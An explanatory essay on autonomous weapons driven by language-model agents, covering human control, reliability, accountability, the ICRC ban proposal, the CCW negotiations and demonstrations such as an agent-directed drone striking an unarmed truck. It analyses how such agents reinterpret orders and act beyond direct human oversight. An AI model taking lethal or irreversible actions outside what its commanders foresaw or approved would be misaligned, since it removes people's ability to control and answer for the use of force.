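# Control, reliability and accountability in autonomous weapons that can reason

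## Autonomous weapons and what reasoning adds to them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some are old and simple, such as naval mines and the radar-directed guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship. Much newer software can take an instruction in ordinary language, work out a plan and revise it as events unfold. This software uses large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and also power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Armed forces are testing it for planning operations and directing drones. An autonomous weapon equipped with it would let a commander launch an attack with a one-sentence order and leave the weapon to work out what the order requires. People disagree sharply about whether anyone could control such a weapon or show beforehand that it works, and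 about who would be accountable for the deaths it caused.

Most definitions classify a weapon as autonomous by what it does, regardless of how sophisticated it is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses this approach. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), "without human intervention" means that after a person activates the weapon, sensor readings of heat, movement, shape, weight, or a radar or acoustic signal trigger the use of force. The weapon strikes when the readings fit a *target profile*, a generalised description such as the infrared signature, speed and direction of one type of military vehicle. This method can be simple or complex and does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC (2026) has since noted that, because of this method, the user cannot determine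 in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

This definition excludes much military automation. The ICRC does not count a drone as an autonomous weapon if it only steers itself or locks on to a target a person has already picked, nor does it count decision-support software that recommends targets to an officer. Diplomats have spent years debating what should count in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. The members agreed in Geneva in late 2026 to keep working for another two years, the Turkish outlet Anews reported. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters of the target.

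The group settled on a revised wording in September 2026, and its chair explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he also distinguished two ways of naming a target. Attackers may pick out a particular group themselves, such as one formation they have identified, or they may name a category and let the system find its members. In the second case, the system still counts as autonomous.

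### The kill chain and the people in it

*Kill chain* is the military term for the steps of an attack, from finding a target to assessing the result. Suppose an army is hunting for a rocket launcher. In the finding step, a drone's camera picks up a long vehicle under some trees. In the identification step, an analyst or a program compares the image with known types and concludes that the vehicle is a launcher and not a timber lorry. Somebody then decides whether to strike now, which weapon to use, and how much risk to the farm next door to accept. After the missile strikes, the drone makes another pass to assess the result, and if the launcher is still intact, the chain starts again. Software can help with any of these steps or take them over. An autonomous weapon takes over the steps from selecting the target to striking it.

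A person can have one of three roles during that stretch. A person *in the loop* approves each attack. A person *on the loop* watches and can stop an attack, which otherwise goes ahead. A person *out of the loop* does neither. A weapon with a person in the loop is not autonomous in the sense used here, even if it flies itself, but a weapon with a person on the loop is. The ICRC reports that almost all existing autonomous weapons are supervised in real time by an operator who can intervene, which puts the operator on the loop. United States policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which can be less than having a person in the loop.

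Approving a plan is easy to confuse with approving an attack. An officer might approve a plan at 9:00 to strike "enemy trucks on the north road", and a drone might hit one of those trucks at 9:40. The officer approved only a category of targets and the machine selected the truck, so the officer was on the loop at best for that strike.

### Two machines, step by step

A radar-homing loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Before launch, the crew loads the signatures of the enemy's air-defence radars and sets a search area and a time limit. When the munition's receiver picks up a transmission, the onboard computer compares its frequency and pulse pattern with the stored signatures. If the match is good enough, the munition dives and explodes. If not, it keeps circling until the time runs out. Nobody knows at launch which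 radar it will hit, or whether it will hit any, but people have already fixed what counts as a target, and nothing the munition detects in flight changes that.

The second machine contains a *language-model agent*, which is a language model connected to memory and tools so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how these parts work together. The model receives a goal in plain words and a description of the situation. It breaks the goal into smaller tasks and uses a tool for the next one, for example to query a database, run code or redirect a camera. The tool returns its result as new text, the model compares it with the goal, and the cycle repeats until the goal counts as met. The memory holds earlier steps, so the agent can give less weight to a sensor that gave poor readings in fog an hour ago.

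Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, gives several illustrations of what this could do on a battlefield. They are thought-out examples, not records of systems in use:

- A commander says that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent searches all the available feeds and finds that three cameras caught a little blue, consistent with the hostage's clothing. Nobody had programmed a search for blue.
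- A radar puts a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a video tracker puts it at 38. The agent treats the two readings as one vehicle seen from different angles and with different delays, where older software would need a hand-written rule for that pair of sensors.
- An order to keep control of the air over a sector turns into sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and interception. When a new radar track appears, or communications fail, the agent reorders the sub-goals or drops some of them, and no person rewrites the task list.

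People interpret the order before launching the radar-homing munition, whereas the agent's software does much of the interpretation after launch, using sensor data and messages. Davidovic argues that this shift makes human judgement ineffectual in the parts of the kill chain where such agents work.

People often call what the agent does "human-like reasoning". This can mean that the software interprets intent, so that an instruction to hold a bridge also rules out blowing it up. It can mean weighing conflicting aims, such as speed against certainty. It can also mean giving reasons in sentences that a person can read and dispute, though these may not be a faithful account of the computation behind the action. A *reasoning system* is software that interprets a goal, forms a plan, weighs evidence and revises the plan. The term describes a function and does not imply consciousness or moral understanding.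 A model can write a competent paragraph on why a driver's life should count without that life mattering to it. Davidovic puts "reason" and "understand" in inverted commas when she describes these agents.

Autonomy and reasoning can also occur separately, though weapons that combine them are the difficult case. A mine is autonomous but does not reason. An agent that drafts a list of targets for an officer to approve one by one does reason, in the functional sense, but it is not an autonomous weapon.

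### Three duties and three questions

Three duties in the law of armed conflict apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. *Distinction* means that attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm that attackers should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. *Precautions* require those who plan and decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duties are set out mainly in Articles 48, 51, 52 and 57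 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC also regards them as customary law. They fall on people, and in the ICRC's view a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and has to judge whether it is lawful, even though some promoters of autonomous weapons speak of the system's "decision".

Arguments about these weapons tend to mix three separate questions. The first is about control, or whether people can set the weapon's aim, follow what it is doing and stop it. The second is about reliability, or whether it works as intended, including in bad weather and against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The third is about accountability, or who answers for it when the weapon kills somebody unlawfully. A weapon can meet one of these standards and fail another. A mine may work exactly as its designers intended even though nobody can call it back. A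 drone may respond to its pilot's every movement but have a faulty camera. A commander may be clearly accountable for launching a weapon that nobody could stop by the time it went wrong, and a weapon under full human control can be used to carry out a criminal order.

### An order about a river

A commander orders eight armed drones to "stop vehicles carrying ammunition across the river and avoid harm to civilians". A human lieutenant could fill in much of what the order leaves unsaid from training, from the morning's briefing and from knowing the commander. A weapon of the radar-homing type could not take the order at all. Somebody would first have to turn it into a profile, say the outline and heat signature of one model of army truck, with a search area and a time limit, and no such profile captures "carrying ammunition". A language-model agent could take the sentence as it stands. To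 act on it, the software would have to settle at least the following:

- "Stop" could mean destroying a truck, disabling its engine, cratering the approach road or dropping the bridge. Without the bridge, nobody else gets across either.
- Ammunition under a tarpaulin is invisible from the air. The agent would have to infer the cargo from indirect signs, such as where the truck loaded, how low it rides and what travels with it, and then fix how much confidence is enough to fire.
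- "Across the river" does not settle whether a loaded truck parked a kilometre short of the bank is a target yet, or whether one that has already crossed still is.
- "Avoid" could be absolute, in which case one bus in the queue rules out a strike. It could also mean keeping harm low, which is closer to the legal rule of proportionality and permits a good deal more.
- The order has no end time. If the two sides agree a ceasefire at noon, somebody has to make sure the drones get the news and treat it as overriding the task.
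- Eight drones need a division of labour: how many look and how many strike, whether to spend the last warhead on a doubtful truck, when to ask the commander, and what to do if jamming cuts the link.

The hardest of these choices arises when the two parts of the order conflict. Suppose a truck that is probably carrying ammunition joins a queue of family cars at the bridge. If the drones wait, the ammunition may get across, but if they fire, the explosion may reach the cars, especially if the truck is in fact loaded. The outcome will depend on how the software weights the two aims, which the commander never specified.

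Trucks are also difficult targets in law. A tank is always a military objective by its nature, but a civilian truck that an army has requisitioned is one only while the army uses it. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant to strike repurposed utility trucks runs a high risk of reacting to similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. An agent that can reason about context might do better than a fixed target profile, for example by noticing mattresses on the roof. It might also misidentify a truck by combining weak clues into a convincing but wrong explanation. Testing is needed to find out which happens more often.

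The commander could give this order while in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. In the loop, the commander approves or refuses each proposed strike, which could mean eight decisions in a few minutes. On the loop, the commander watches eight feeds, ready to abort. Out of the loop, the drones cross the ridge, the link drops, and the commander learns afterwards how they interpreted "stop". Under the chair's September 2026 reading, the drones are autonomous weapons in the last two arrangements, because "vehicles carrying ammunition" is a category and the drones select the vehicles that fit it.

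### What is in service and what is on trial

Older autonomous weapons are already in service. The ICRC lists mines, sensor-fused munitions, certain loitering munitions, close-in guns on ships, and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets before they hit a tank. Some of these work autonomously only in certain modes. Armed forces have generally used the weapons other than mines against things that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and many cannot move. Armies have laid mines with far less restraint, killing and injuring many civilians.

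Reports of machines that seek out and attack people are harder to assess. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that a Kargu-2 drone had attacked people in Libya the year before. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, a claim that remains unproven. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far a person took part in a given attack. A Ukrainian drone-maker said the machines destroyed whatever they found in a given area, which sounds like target recognition with a very broad profile rather than the interpretation of an order.

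Militaries use language models mainly outside weapons themselves, in planning, intelligence analysis and the tasking of vehicles. Davidovic points to their use in the 2026 war on Iran and quotes the Pentagon's artificial-intelligence strategy of January 2026, which foresees agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military, has prototyped a team of language-model agents for mission planning. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) concerns a tool closer to the use of weapons, but giving a commander options is still decision support. Outsiders cannot tell whether some products use language models. Lattice, a battle-management platform from the defence company Anduril, merges data from thousands of sensors and can pass tasks to weapons, but Davidovic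 found no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it.

The best-documented attempt to let a commander direct a fleet of drones in plain language is a Pentagon prize contest worth up to $100 million, which opened on 13 January 2026. The winning software should turn a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for many different machines. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the later phases include finding targets and ultimately engaging them. On 19 November the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and described it as putting "the operator at the center", according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). There is little evidence to check that description against so far. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle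 Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators have put the entries through live tests, but that the department will publish results only when the competition ends. Coordinating a swarm is also difficult in itself. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* points out that drone light shows follow pre-programmed routes under central control, and that swarming under jamming is not yet dependable.

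Some of those involved want to keep the language model in a narrow role. Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) said that OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, with no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. The Decoder reports that several defence officials want the same limit for generative AI in general. It also reports that SpaceX and xAI are collaborating on the whole project. Some commands require more interpretation than others. "Drone three, climb to two hundred metres" needs very little, but the river order cannot become digital instructions until someone or something has decided what "stop" and "avoid" mean. If the language model decides that, it has shaped the targeting. ExecutiveGov's *DIU Opens SWAP-USV Sprint 2 for Maritime Counter-Air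 Systems* reports that a second Pentagon contest, for armed uncrewed boats, requires human-in-the-loop controls at later stages, for arming, firing and aborting, as well as compatibility with the drone-tasking software from the first contest.

No confirmed case is publicly known of a fielded weapon in which a language model selects and attacks targets without a person's approval, though secrecy could hide one. The closest public example is a demonstration by Scout AI, an American start-up, at a closed site in central California. Jacobs describes it in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. Someone typed a command into the company's Fury software. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) planned the mission and passed parts of it to models about a tenth that size on a ground vehicle and on the drones. The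 vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them flew into an unarmed truck and blew it up, with no human intervention in real time. The company's published example of such an order names a single blue truck and gives its distance from an airfield, which leaves far less open to interpretation than the river order does.

Nearly everything else known about Fury comes from its maker. Scout AI's press release, which seems to describe the same demonstration, says that Fury submits its plan to the commander for approval before carrying it out, a step missing from Jacobs's account. According to the release, the software then adjusts the approved plan as the situation changes. New Atlas repeats the company's claim that Fury can read the technical manual of an unfamiliar robot and work out how to use it. The company also told reporters that its software follows defined rules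 of engagement and the Geneva Conventions, but one staged strike on an empty truck cannot test that. Scout AI said the system was at least a year from being ready to deploy. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who thinks the United States needs to pursue this technology, told reporters that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably, given that civilian versions sometimes fail at online shopping.

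## The case for prohibition

The best-known campaigns no longer ask for a ban on every autonomous weapon, though one of them originally did. Human Rights Watch (2012) joined a Harvard law clinic in calling for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. In *A hazard to human rights* (2025), it instead proposed banning weapons that target people and weapons that do not allow *meaningful human control*, with rules for other autonomous weapons. Definitions of meaningful human control differ, but they share the idea that people must understand, direct and answer for a weapon's use of force.

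In October 2023, António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly asked governments to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can predict. They gave control by machine-learning algorithms as an example, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The coalition Stop Killer Robots had already welcomed the ICRC's call for new law as "a very significant step" in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*.

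Progress in AI would affect the arguments for these bans in different ways. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (Skerker, Purves and Jenkins) separates technical objections from objections of principle. Technical objections, such as mistakes about who is a lawful target, would lose their force if machines became good enough. Objections of principle would count against a weapon even if it produced the best possible results, and supporters of a ban present objections about dignity and motives as being of this kind. Unpredictability fits neither category well, because it may increase as the software improves.

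### What the Red Cross would ban and what it would restrict

The ICRC has put forward a detailed proposal. It would ban any autonomous weapon whose design or manner of use prevents the user from understanding, predicting and explaining what it does. Weapons that incorporate machine learning and certain swarms are its likely examples. It would also ban weapons that people design or use to attack human beings directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within these limits:

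- The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- It may operate only for a limited time, in a limited area and for a limited number of strikes.
- Users may activate it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself.

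The radar-homing munition described earlier could stay in service under these rules if its crew used it away from civilians. A commander could not give an autonomous weapon the order to stop ammunition trucks at the river, because the trucks are not military by nature and families are queuing at the bridge. If the commander cannot foresee how the software will interpret "stop", the ban on unpredictable weapons may also apply.

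Landmine law set a precedent for treating people and objects differently. States agreed to restrict landmines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996 by requiring fencing, monitoring and time limits. In 1997 a large majority of states concluded that these rules were not enough and banned mines that a person sets off, but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC wants governments to act earlier this time, as they did with blinding lasers, because military powers are reluctant to give up a weapon before their rivals do.

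### Mistakes about people

The ICRC's legal argument against autonomous anti-personnel weapons starts from how quickly a person's status can change. A soldier becomes protected from attack when he surrenders or when a wound leaves him defenceless. To a sensor, someone laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like someone about to shoulder it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because France and Belgium treat it as surrender while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate.

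A civilian's legal protection from attack can also depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain keeps that protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while doing so, and a camera would record the same theft in both cases. The danger grows with scale, because a large swarm that could not recognise surrender or injury would go on striking people already out of the fight. This could breach the rule against conducting hostilities so as to leave no survivors.

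Much of this argument depends on what machines can do now. The ICRC doubts that a weapon working from a target profile can recognise signs of surrender. A language-model agent can take in more context than a profile contains, and a future one might recognise most surrenders.

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022) explains why complying with the law would still be difficult. The laws of war combine very specific commands with very general rules, and much depends on words such as "reasonable". Article 57 requires all reasonable precautions in operations at sea or in the air, and how restrictive that is depends on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Soldiers mostly grasp such distinctions without being able to define them, but engineers have to build that ability into a machine. Schieman, who teaches at West Point, considers it an empirical question whether they can succeed.

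Schieman also recounts the roboticist Ronald Arkin's opposing argument from 2009 that a robot would not be angry or afraid, and that engineers could make it more cautious than a soldier about harm to civilians. It would only need to be better than the troops it replaced, not perfect. Arkin cited a US Army survey of soldiers back from Iraq that found permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. If he turns out to be right, mistakes about people will no longer be a reason for a ban. No public evidence yet shows that a reasoning weapon meets his standard.

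### Effects that a commander cannot foresee

The argument from unpredictability does not require the weapon to be less accurate than a soldier. In the ICRC's version it has these steps:

1. Attackers must direct every strike at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when or where. Before activating the weapon, the user must therefore be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful.
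3. Nobody can be satisfied of this without being able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will behave in the conditions of use.
4. Some autonomous weapons make such understanding impossible.
5. Therefore it is unlawful to use them.

The ICRC compares using an autonomous weapon whose effects cannot be foreseen to blind firing. If the effects would be unforeseeable in all normal use, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and no army may have it. If they are unforeseeable only in a certain place, the weapon itself is not unlawful, but using it to attack there is. For example, it would be unlawful to launch a weapon against troop carriers without knowing which other vehicles in the area could trigger it.

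The ICRC concedes that views differ on when an attack begins. It holds that each engagement is an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon, since no human intervention is needed after that. This view fits its belief that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful. Somebody who thinks software could make part of this judgement at the moment of the strike would not accept that the user must make all of it before activating the weapon.

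Comparing autonomous weapons with artillery, as critics often do, does not answer the argument for prohibition. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it either, but has chosen the place and the moment and knows roughly how far the blast will reach. Mines are a closer comparison, since nobody knows who or what will set one off, but most states have banned anti-personnel mines, so they do not help the critics' case.

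A better reply is that a careful commander can make up for a weapon's limits. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri, who argued in 2018 that a machine need not be a sophisticated moral thinker if a conscientious officer uses it only where it can identify permissible targets. This argument succeeds against a ban on all autonomous weapons, and the ICRC in effect accepts it, since it would allow some of them under strict limits. But the argument does not justify using a weapon whose behaviour the officer cannot foresee, because the officer then cannot tell which settings are safe.

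Engineers can train an image recogniser, freeze it and measure how often it errs in the conditions they expect, so Guterres and Spoljaric went too far in calling machine learning "fundamentally unpredictable". But conditions in war may be different. A report to the RCRC Conference (2022), a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, describes such systems as "brittle", meaning that they can fail unpredictably in real situations, and adds that opponents can manipulate them.

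A language-model agent's behaviour can also change during a mission as new information comes in, even if its trained parameters do not. The better it gets at finding ways to carry out an order, the more possibilities the commander has to consider beforehand. The radar-homing munition has only two options, whereas a capable agent given the river order has many. Better reasoning could also bring the agent's choices closer to what the commander wanted, which would make them easier to predict. It is unclear which effect would be larger, so greater capability alone does not answer this objection.

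### Whether a machine may take a life

Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, and the philosopher Peter Asaro objected to autonomous killing on grounds that do not depend on error. Their concern is with what the person under attack is owed:

1. To kill a person deliberately is to wrong them unless somebody who can grasp what a human life is has decided on it.
2. No machine can grasp what a human life is.
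3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no human being has decided on that person's death.
4. Therefore the killing wrongs that person, even if the target was lawful and nobody else came to harm.

Human Rights Watch (2024) quotes Heyns as saying that people "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Asaro made a legal version of this objection in 2012. Skerker and colleagues report that he understands due process as a right to question whether a rule fits one's case and to appeal to a human being's understanding. His argument is more persuasive for policing than for battle, where soldiers do not normally get a hearing before an attack. Human Rights Watch does expect police forces to use autonomous weapons, and its *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) lists the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy among those at stake.

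Artillery is a bigger problem for the argument from dignity than for the argument from unpredictability. A gun crew seldom considers the people under its shells one by one. If dignity required someone to decide on each death individually, much lawful warfare would violate it, and autonomous weapons would not be a special case. The artillery objection therefore succeeds against the simple version of the argument.

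The philosopher Robert Sparrow is better known for arguing that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's crimes, but he also makes a case for prohibition that does not depend on that claim. He takes from Thomas Nagel the idea that just killing in war involves a relationship between two people, in which the attacker acknowledges whatever makes the other a legitimate target. Skerker and colleagues object that Nagel was concerned with why someone is attacked, so a machine that aimed only at armed soldiers could meet his standard better than a bomb that also kills people nearby. In his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow discusses whether some weapons are evil in themselves. He acknowledges that this is difficult to maintain when even anti-personnel mines can defend an installation behind fences and warning signs. Skerker and colleagues reply that poison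 gas and napalm are considered evil because they are cruel, which a precise robot need not be.

They then offer their own repaired version of the argument. On their account, soldiers on opposing sides may kill each other because we can think of each as having given up the right not to be attacked by opponents who follow the same rules. People can give up such a right only to someone capable of having duties. To have that capacity, one must appreciate what a life is worth to the person living it, which requires having a life and projects of one's own. A machine has neither, so nobody can have given up the right to a machine. The officer who deploys it cannot pass on a personal permission to kill, just as an accountant with permission to read a client's papers may not send them to another firm. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people who die, but chooses the target and can feel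 the weight of that choice. The comparison with artillery therefore fails as an objection to this version.

The repaired objection has two weaknesses. It assumes that soldiers on both sides of a war have equal permission to kill, which some philosophers reject. It also applies only to machines sophisticated enough to do the targeting themselves, because Skerker and colleagues concede that a simple weapon is only a tool with which the officer does the killing. The objection therefore becomes stronger as machines reason better, and it does not cover the crudest anti-personnel weapons, which are the worst at recognising surrender.

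The dignity argument also does not fit the ICRC's distinction between targeting people and targeting objects very well. An autonomous weapon that selects a tank also kills the crew, and no person has decided on each of those deaths, yet the ICRC would allow the strike. The distinction is easier to defend on the legal ground that a tank's status as a military target is much more stable than a person's.

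### Rules, judgement and the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for objections that no technical progress could remove, and proposed two. The first is about judgement. Danaher's *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) sets it out like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
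2. People cannot reduce it to such a list.
3. Therefore no machine can exercise moral judgement.

The claim that no list of moral principles would be complete has good support. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. The claim that a machine would need such a list has become less plausible. Danaher pointed out at the time that machine learning lets software infer patterns from examples without anyone writing the principles down, and language models now do this with vast amounts of human writing. This does not prove that they have moral judgement, which may require practical wisdom or consciousness, but the lack of a complete rulebook is no longer a good reason to think they could never have it.

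The objection about reasons allows that a machine might choose exactly as a good soldier would:

1. Those who kill in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness.
3. Machines have no such states.
4. Therefore it is wrong to let a machine kill, even when it picks the right target.

The demand for right reasons comes from the just-war tradition, in which Augustine and Aquinas cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his actions. The demand has intuitive appeal. Many people would think it wrong to send a racist to fight in a just war if he enlisted to kill members of a group he hates, even if he never fired at an unlawful target.

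One objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, but soldiers also kill out of hatred or revenge. In later work, Purves, Jenkins and Skerker accept that such a machine cannot act for the wrong reasons either. If most soldiers had evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines. MacIntosh, a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, argues that people have biases while robots could apply the law without any. This reply succeeds if a soldier's actual motive is what matters, but Skerker and colleagues hold that the *capacity* to act for moral reasons matters instead. Even a cruel soldier could have held fire out of respect for a life, which on their view a machine could never do.

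Semler (2025) offers a different reply in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, arguing that an entity with no inner experience could still have moral concepts, understand moral reasons and act on them. If so, the right-reasons objection could in principle be met by better technology, though the bar would be very high. Semler's argument does not settle whether any existing language model meets it.

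### What a ban would give up

In Danaher's invented example, a soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and prone to mistakes picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine that cannot act for moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time. Over a hundred attacks, insisting on the soldier would mean 15 more wrongful ones. The right-reasons objection gives a strong reason against using the machine, but one that a large enough saving in lives could outweigh. Skerker and colleagues likewise do not claim to rule out autonomous weapons in every case. The philosophical objections therefore support a presumption against machines that kill people, but an absolute ban needs further support.

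Opponents of a ban argue mainly that it might lead to more deaths. In the debate *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, one of them calls the present level of civilian deaths "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and thinks that scientists have a duty to reduce it through technology. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) makes the more modest claim that there are strong moral reasons to continue research and not to ban the weapons yet. The case against a ban can also be made without counting lives. *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) defends the use of such weapons from the same just-war assumptions as Sparrow.

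Adopting the ICRC's proposal would mean giving up less than these critics suggest. It would not restrict decision-support software or missiles that steer themselves to a target a person has chosen, so armies could keep much of the benefit of better sensors and greater precision. They would lose the benefit of letting the machine select targets, for example when jamming has cut the link to its operator or there is no time to ask anyone. The greatest loss may come from confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians. If a machine ever became much better than soldiers at telling civilians from fighters, it would save the most lives in a crowded city, where the ICRC would forbid its use.

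It is harder to oppose the ban on unpredictable weapons by promising fewer civilian deaths, because that promise is itself a prediction. The disagreement is about what kind of prediction is good enough. Tests might show that a weapon seldom errs without showing when it will. In its discussion of complex swarms, the ICRC doubts that a commander who knows only probabilities could limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. A defender of the weapon could answer that commanders already rely on probabilities when they fire shells or send inexperienced troops into a town.

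## The case for relying on existing law and commanders

Commanders have always attacked on incomplete knowledge, and the states that wrote the law of armed conflict knew this when they wrote it. Governments and lawyers who see no need for a treaty on autonomous weapons build their case on this fact. They argue that the law already binds everyone who plans or orders an attack, whatever weapon they use. On this view, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has the same duty of care, and the same responsibility for the result, as one who orders an artillery barrage. The United States, Russia and Israel have defended versions of this view in the Geneva talks. In September 2026 Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that the United States and Russia do not support legally binding rules, according to Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian report based on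 the Washington Post.

### Duties that fall on people

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* makes the central claim that distinction and proportionality are obligations of persons, and that an object cannot have an obligation. Nobody therefore has to show that a machine can "comply with" proportionality, any more than they would for an artillery shell. Instead, the people who launch the weapon need good grounds to expect lawful results.

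Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American experts on military law, developed the argument in 2013 by distinguishing whether a weapon is lawful from whether a particular use of it is. A weapon is unlawful in itself if, for example, nobody can aim it at a specific military objective, and an autonomous weapon need not have that defect. Whether a use is lawful depends on where and when it happens. If a machine cannot tell a farmer from a soldier, an army could still lawfully send it to hunt tanks in an empty desert, but sending it into a market town would break existing law. A ban would rule out the lawful use in order to prevent one that is already illegal.

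Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that software would soon be able to weigh military advantage against civilian harm during a battle, and expected people to set cautious limits on civilian harm beforehand. They thought a person would always be answerable for what the machine did, because people would set those limits and send it out, though whether a criminal court could convict that person is a harder question.

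Supporters of this view agree with the ICRC that existing law forbids launching a weapon whose effects the user cannot foresee. The dispute is over whether states should agree on the limits in advance or leave commanders and government lawyers to work them out case by case.

One objection to agreeing in advance is that nobody can define the weapons well enough. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* cites guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells, which can fit several of the Pentagon's definitions depending on their mode. This seems a weak reason to reject a treaty. The Pentagon regulates such weapons by applying its rules to any system with an autonomous mode, and its definition of an autonomous weapon is very close to the one diplomats are using in Geneva.

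### Speed, jamming and rivals

The practical arguments are stronger. Suppose a warship's radar first picks up ten missiles at a distance of 20 kilometres, flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 67 seconds, so an officer who had to approve each shot would have less than seven seconds per missile. Navies have long accepted automatic fire in this situation. A rule that a person must approve every attack would get people on the ship killed, but the ICRC's proposal contains no such rule. Missiles are military by nature, and there are often no civilians in the sea around a warship, so most of these defences could stay in service under the proposal.

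A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy argues in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, that the war in Ukraine showed why armies need AI-enabled weapons, because jamming and other electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. How much autonomy this justifies depends on when the pilot loses the link to the drone. If the pilot has already picked out a tank, the drone only has to track it for the last few hundred metres, which does not make it an autonomous weapon. The case for letting the drone select its own target arises when nobody could have picked the target beforehand. For example, a missile launcher might leave its hiding place after the link is lost, and it would be free to fire if the drone had to turn back.

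The third argument is that rivals will field such weapons anyway. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump accused America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If that is right, a treaty would mainly restrain the states that intended to comply. This is a serious problem for any arms agreement, and a worse one for an agreement about software, where cheating is hard to detect. But the argument justifies some weapons better than others. An army facing an enemy swarm needs a defence that works at the swarm's speed, but that doesn't mean it needs machines that choose human targets on their own.

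The United States and Russia, though rivals, both had several safeguards removed from the draft text on the last day of talks in Geneva in September 2026, according to the Washington Post's sources, as relayed by UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. One safeguard would have required a person to verify AI-selected targets before a strike. Others would have required systems to operate "predictably" and "reliably".

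Removing the first is consistent with the view that existing law suffices. The law requires people to do everything feasible to verify a target but does not specify who must do so or when, so a human check on every target would be a new duty. The other deletions are harder to reconcile with that view, because a commander can only take responsibility for a weapon's effects if its behaviour is reasonably predictable. The session was closed, the sources are anonymous, and neither government has explained its reasons.

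### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

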